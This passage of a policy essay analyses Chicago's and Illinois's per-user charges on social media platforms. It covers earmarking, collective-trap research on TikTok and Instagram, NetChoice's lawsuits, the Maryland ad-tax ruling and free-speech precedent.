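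Chicago's tax probably won't raise advertising prices, at least in the short run, although NetChoice predicts that it will and that the city's restaurants and car dealers will end up paying. The tax doesn't depend on how many advertisements a platform sells or at what price, so if higher prices would bring in more profit, the platform could have charged them already. American sportsbooks keep their odds the same in high-tax states for a similar reason. Walczak, of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that usually favours lower and simpler taxes, raises a more plausible worry in *Illinois’ New Social Media Tax Is a Shambles*. He thinks a charge per account will encourage companies to put services behind paywalls, verify identities and ban second accounts, which would hurt poorer people who depend on free services. The effect is probably small at 50 cents a month, but it would grow with the rate.

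The flat charge therefore corrects very little. Illinois has also passed a separate law that directly targets platform design, covering "addictive feeds" for users under 18. Pritzker signed it on 31 July 2026 and it takes effect in 2028, according to Rock Fusco & Connelly's *Illinois Enacts Children’s Social Media Safety Act*. A company can comply with that law by changing what it shows to children, but changing its feed won't lower the fee.

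### What it means to earmark the money

Even if the tax does not reduce the harm, its revenue might still pay for treatment. Chicago's law reserves the revenue for a particular purpose. Funding a clinic would help people who are ill, whereas an equal refund to all residents would go mostly to people who are not.

Earmarking doesn't show that the companies owe the money, though. Suppose the clinics cost $100 million a year and social media causes a fifth of the cases they treat. On the mayor's fair-share principle, the companies should pay $20 million. Charging them $49.2 million would be justified only if social media caused nearly half of the cases. Someone has to estimate that share, and knowing that the clinics need funding doesn't help.

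A government also can't work out the right rate for a corrective tax from the cost of treatment. That cost leaves out harm to people who never seek treatment, such as a girl who feels wretched after an evening on Instagram, and it includes care for some patients who would have been ill anyway. As Allcott and colleagues argued about Philadelphia's soda tax, a good programme is worth funding whether or not the tax exists.

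The new tax may not increase the clinics' funding. If a city already gives them $80 million from general taxation, it can replace $49 million of that with revenue from the new tax and spend the freed money on roads. The clinics still have $80 million, and the companies have in effect paid for the roads. An earmark prevents this only if the law also stops the council from cutting its existing contribution. The Illinois fee is tied even less closely to mental health. Supporters say it will also pay for schools and other priorities, according to Cities 92.9, a local radio station.

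Chicago has not yet used the earmarked money to treat anyone. The city is holding the money while the lawsuit continues because it might have to give it back.

### A platform that its own users would rather not have

One kind of harm from social media doesn't fit neatly under either justification. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied college students who used TikTok and Instagram. They asked the students, with real money at stake, how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. They then asked how the students would value having other students deactivate too.

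| Average value for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user needs to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| What a user would pay for everyone to leave, including himself | $28 | $10 |
| What a person without an account would pay for others to leave | $67 | $39 |

The first row is the usual measure of how much people value a product, and it makes both platforms look very valuable. The second suggests that the average user would be better off without them. The researchers estimate that 64 per cent of TikTok's active users and 48 per cent of Instagram's were worse off because the platform existed. They call this a *product market trap*. People join mainly because being left out is unpleasant when their friends are there.

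A student in this position is not making a mistake, because leaving alone really would cost her $59. She therefore has no internality, and neither better information nor more self-control would help. The harm comes from other people's use, which makes it an externality. But nearly all the people harmed are users themselves, and each of them adds slightly to the pressure on the rest. Asking who bears the harm easily separates a polluter from his neighbour, but here the answer is "users", even though the argument for acting is Pigouvian. Counting only the harm to non-users would omit everyone who joined to avoid being left out.

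The student's consent also counts for less than it seems to, because she agreed to use the platform only after her friends had made it hard to refuse. Mill might not have accepted this argument, since her friends have no duty to plan their parties where she can see them. Being left out is closer to the vague injury he thought society should tolerate than to breathing someone else's smoke.

A small tax wouldn't help either. Suppose 11 friends all use an app that leaves each of them $2 a month worse off than if it didn't exist. Anyone who stays off it loses $1 a month for each friend who is on it. The first person to leave would therefore lose $10 instead of $2, so everyone stays. A tax of $1 on each user would leave them all on the app and another $1 worse off. The tax would have to be more than $8 to make the first person leave. Each departure would then make it easier for the next person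 to leave, until everyone had left.

The joint formula for corrective taxes gives the wrong answer in this example. It measures how much harm one more user does to other people, which is zero when everybody is already on the app because there are no outsiders left to harm. Yet the group as a whole loses $22 a month. The friends need a way to leave together. A school that bans phones at lunch lets them do so for an hour, which a tax of 50 cents a month could not do. Going by the experiment, the tax would have to be more than a hundred times as high to persuade the average TikTok user to leave without the others.

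The results cover only four weeks and come from students, whose friends are mostly the same age and in the same place. Someone who uses Facebook to keep up with cousins abroad may not be in a trap at all.

Companion chatbots seem less likely to produce such a trap, because conversations with them are private and people without one aren't left out of anything. But they could produce a slower version. If a woman's friends spend their evenings with chatbots and stop calling her, she has more reason to get one herself, and all of them might prefer the way things were before. Zhao and colleagues' trial suggests that this is possible, and repeating Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment with companion users would be a good test. If users would have to be paid, say, $50 to give up their chatbot on their own but would pay to have their whole circle give theirs up, they are in a trap, and a tax meant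 to correct self-control problems would address the wrong problem.

### What the lawsuits claim

NetChoice sued Chicago on 13 March 2026 in a state court and made four claims.

- The tax breaks the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a federal law of 1998 that forbids states and cities to tax online commerce in a discriminatory way.
- It violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press.
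- It breaches the Illinois constitution, because a city needs the legislature's permission to tax an occupation.
- It is unfair to business between states, because two places could tax the same user. NetChoice's example is a student from New York who attends university in Chicago.

On 11 September NetChoice sued Illinois over its social media fee, and separately over a new 10 per cent tax on targeted online advertising. Those suits rely on the Internet Tax Freedom Act and the First Amendment.

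Officials sound confident. Reed quotes Jung Yoon, the mayor's policy chief, as saying the city drafted the tax with the legal limits in mind and has "strong defensible arguments". Pritzker defended counting the social media fee towards the coming year's budget, though he had left out the advertising tax because he was less sure of it.

Under the federal act, a tax is discriminatory if the government doesn't also tax similar goods or services provided offline. It is hard to decide which offline services resemble social media. NetChoice cites a 1998 committee report in which one of the act's sponsors explained that services with no offline equivalent would be protected from tax altogether. Chicago could answer that it has long taxed amusements, at 9 per cent of the ticket price for live events and 10.25 per cent of the price of online ones. Because a percentage tax on a free service raises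 nothing, a charge per user may be the only way to include social media. That is a fair argument for taxing social media in some way, but Chicago doesn't impose a similar charge on theatres, such as 50 cents a month for each person on their mailing lists.

Calling the charge a fee may not exempt it from the act. The act exempts fees for a specific privilege, service or benefit, and it is hard to see what Instagram gets in return. Staats (2026) notes in *3 New Taxes for the Digital Age* that the Secretary of State will collect the fee, while the state's revenue department will collect the advertising tax. Staats, who heads a taxpayers' group, testified against both.

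### What the Maryland ruling adds

Maryland tried to tax digital advertising several years before Illinois did. In August 2026 the state's tax court struck down the tax and ordered refunds to Apple, Google and Peacock TV, according to ABC News' *Maryland tax court voids digital ad tax* (2026). *Maryland ruling may impact new Illinois taxes* (Talamonti, 2026) reports that the court found that the tax violated the Internet Tax Freedom Act and the Constitution's Commerce and Due Process Clauses.

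The ruling does not bind Illinois courts. Walczak told Talamonti that those courts would be reading the same laws and would probably reach the same result, and that some of the arguments are even stronger against the social media fee because the state drafted it so badly. He is probably right about the advertising tax, since a billboard is an obvious offline equivalent of a banner advertisement and Illinois doesn't tax billboards in the same way. The ruling is a weaker guide to the social media fee, which has no such obvious offline equivalent. Talamonti also doesn't list free speech among the grounds, and it may be the harder problem for both Chicago and Illinois.

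### Why speech is harder to tax than electricity

In 1983, in a case brought by the Minneapolis Star, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that a legislature is unlikely to set a crippling tax if every business has to pay it, because too many voters would object. That protection weakens when only the press pays, and the mere threat of a higher rate could make newspapers more careful about criticising the government. Minnesota's need for money did not justify the tax, because the state could have taxed businesses in general.

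NetChoice argues that social media companies are in the same position as those newspapers. In 2024 the Supreme Court accepted that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. Chicago's tax applies only to such platforms and exempts small ones, much as Minnesota's tax exempted most small papers. It also exempts any "bona fide news" site, so an official has to decide what counts as news.

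Virginia's tax on data centres' electricity avoids most of these legal problems. The rate is the same whether the computers are publishing a newspaper or calculating a payroll, and a company can't lower its bill by changing what it says. Buying power from a utility is also not the kind of online transaction that the Internet Tax Freedom Act protects. But taxing something physical isn't enough to avoid the problems, since the tax in the Minnesota case was on paper and ink. A tax only on electricity used to run chatbots would be much closer to that one.

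Both governments face a legal problem whether they justify the charge as a way to raise revenue or as a way to protect mental health. The 1983 decision counts against the revenue justification. Reducing harm is a more serious purpose, but under the strictest test the charge must closely fit that purpose, and one that ignores users' ages, their hours of use and the platform's design does not. Techdirt treats Pritzker's remarks about protecting children as an admission that he is punishing companies for their editorial choices. That seems too strong, because a government can worry about autoplay without caring about the content of the videos. A charge based on hours of use or on features such as autoplay would fit the harm better without depending on content, though Illinois would still have to explain why only social media companies should pay it.

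A tax on companion chatbots might face a weaker free-speech objection, because it is less clear that a chatbot's replies are anyone's speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit against Character.AI, declined at that stage of the case to treat the chatbot's replies as protected speech. But chatbot users are also speaking, and they have some right to hear what they choose.

Courts have recently been more willing to let states protect children online. In June 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for Ohio over a law restricting minors' use of social media, a decision that Techdirt's Masnick and Gellis criticize. NetChoice had relied on an earlier ruling against what appears to be the same law in its complaint about Chicago. The new decision may help the Illinois law on addictive feeds more than the fee, because the Ohio law restricts minors' access, while the taxes in Chicago and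 Illinois apply to users of all ages.

No court had ruled on either per-user charge when NetChoice sued the state in September 2026. Chicago's lawyers had said in June that their case was at an early stage. Republican legislators had introduced bills to repeal the state fee. Unless a court or the legislature intervenes, platforms will have to start reporting their Illinois users in January 2027. The law does not define an Illinois user, and Walczak asks whether it includes someone who checks Instagram while changing planes at O'Hare.
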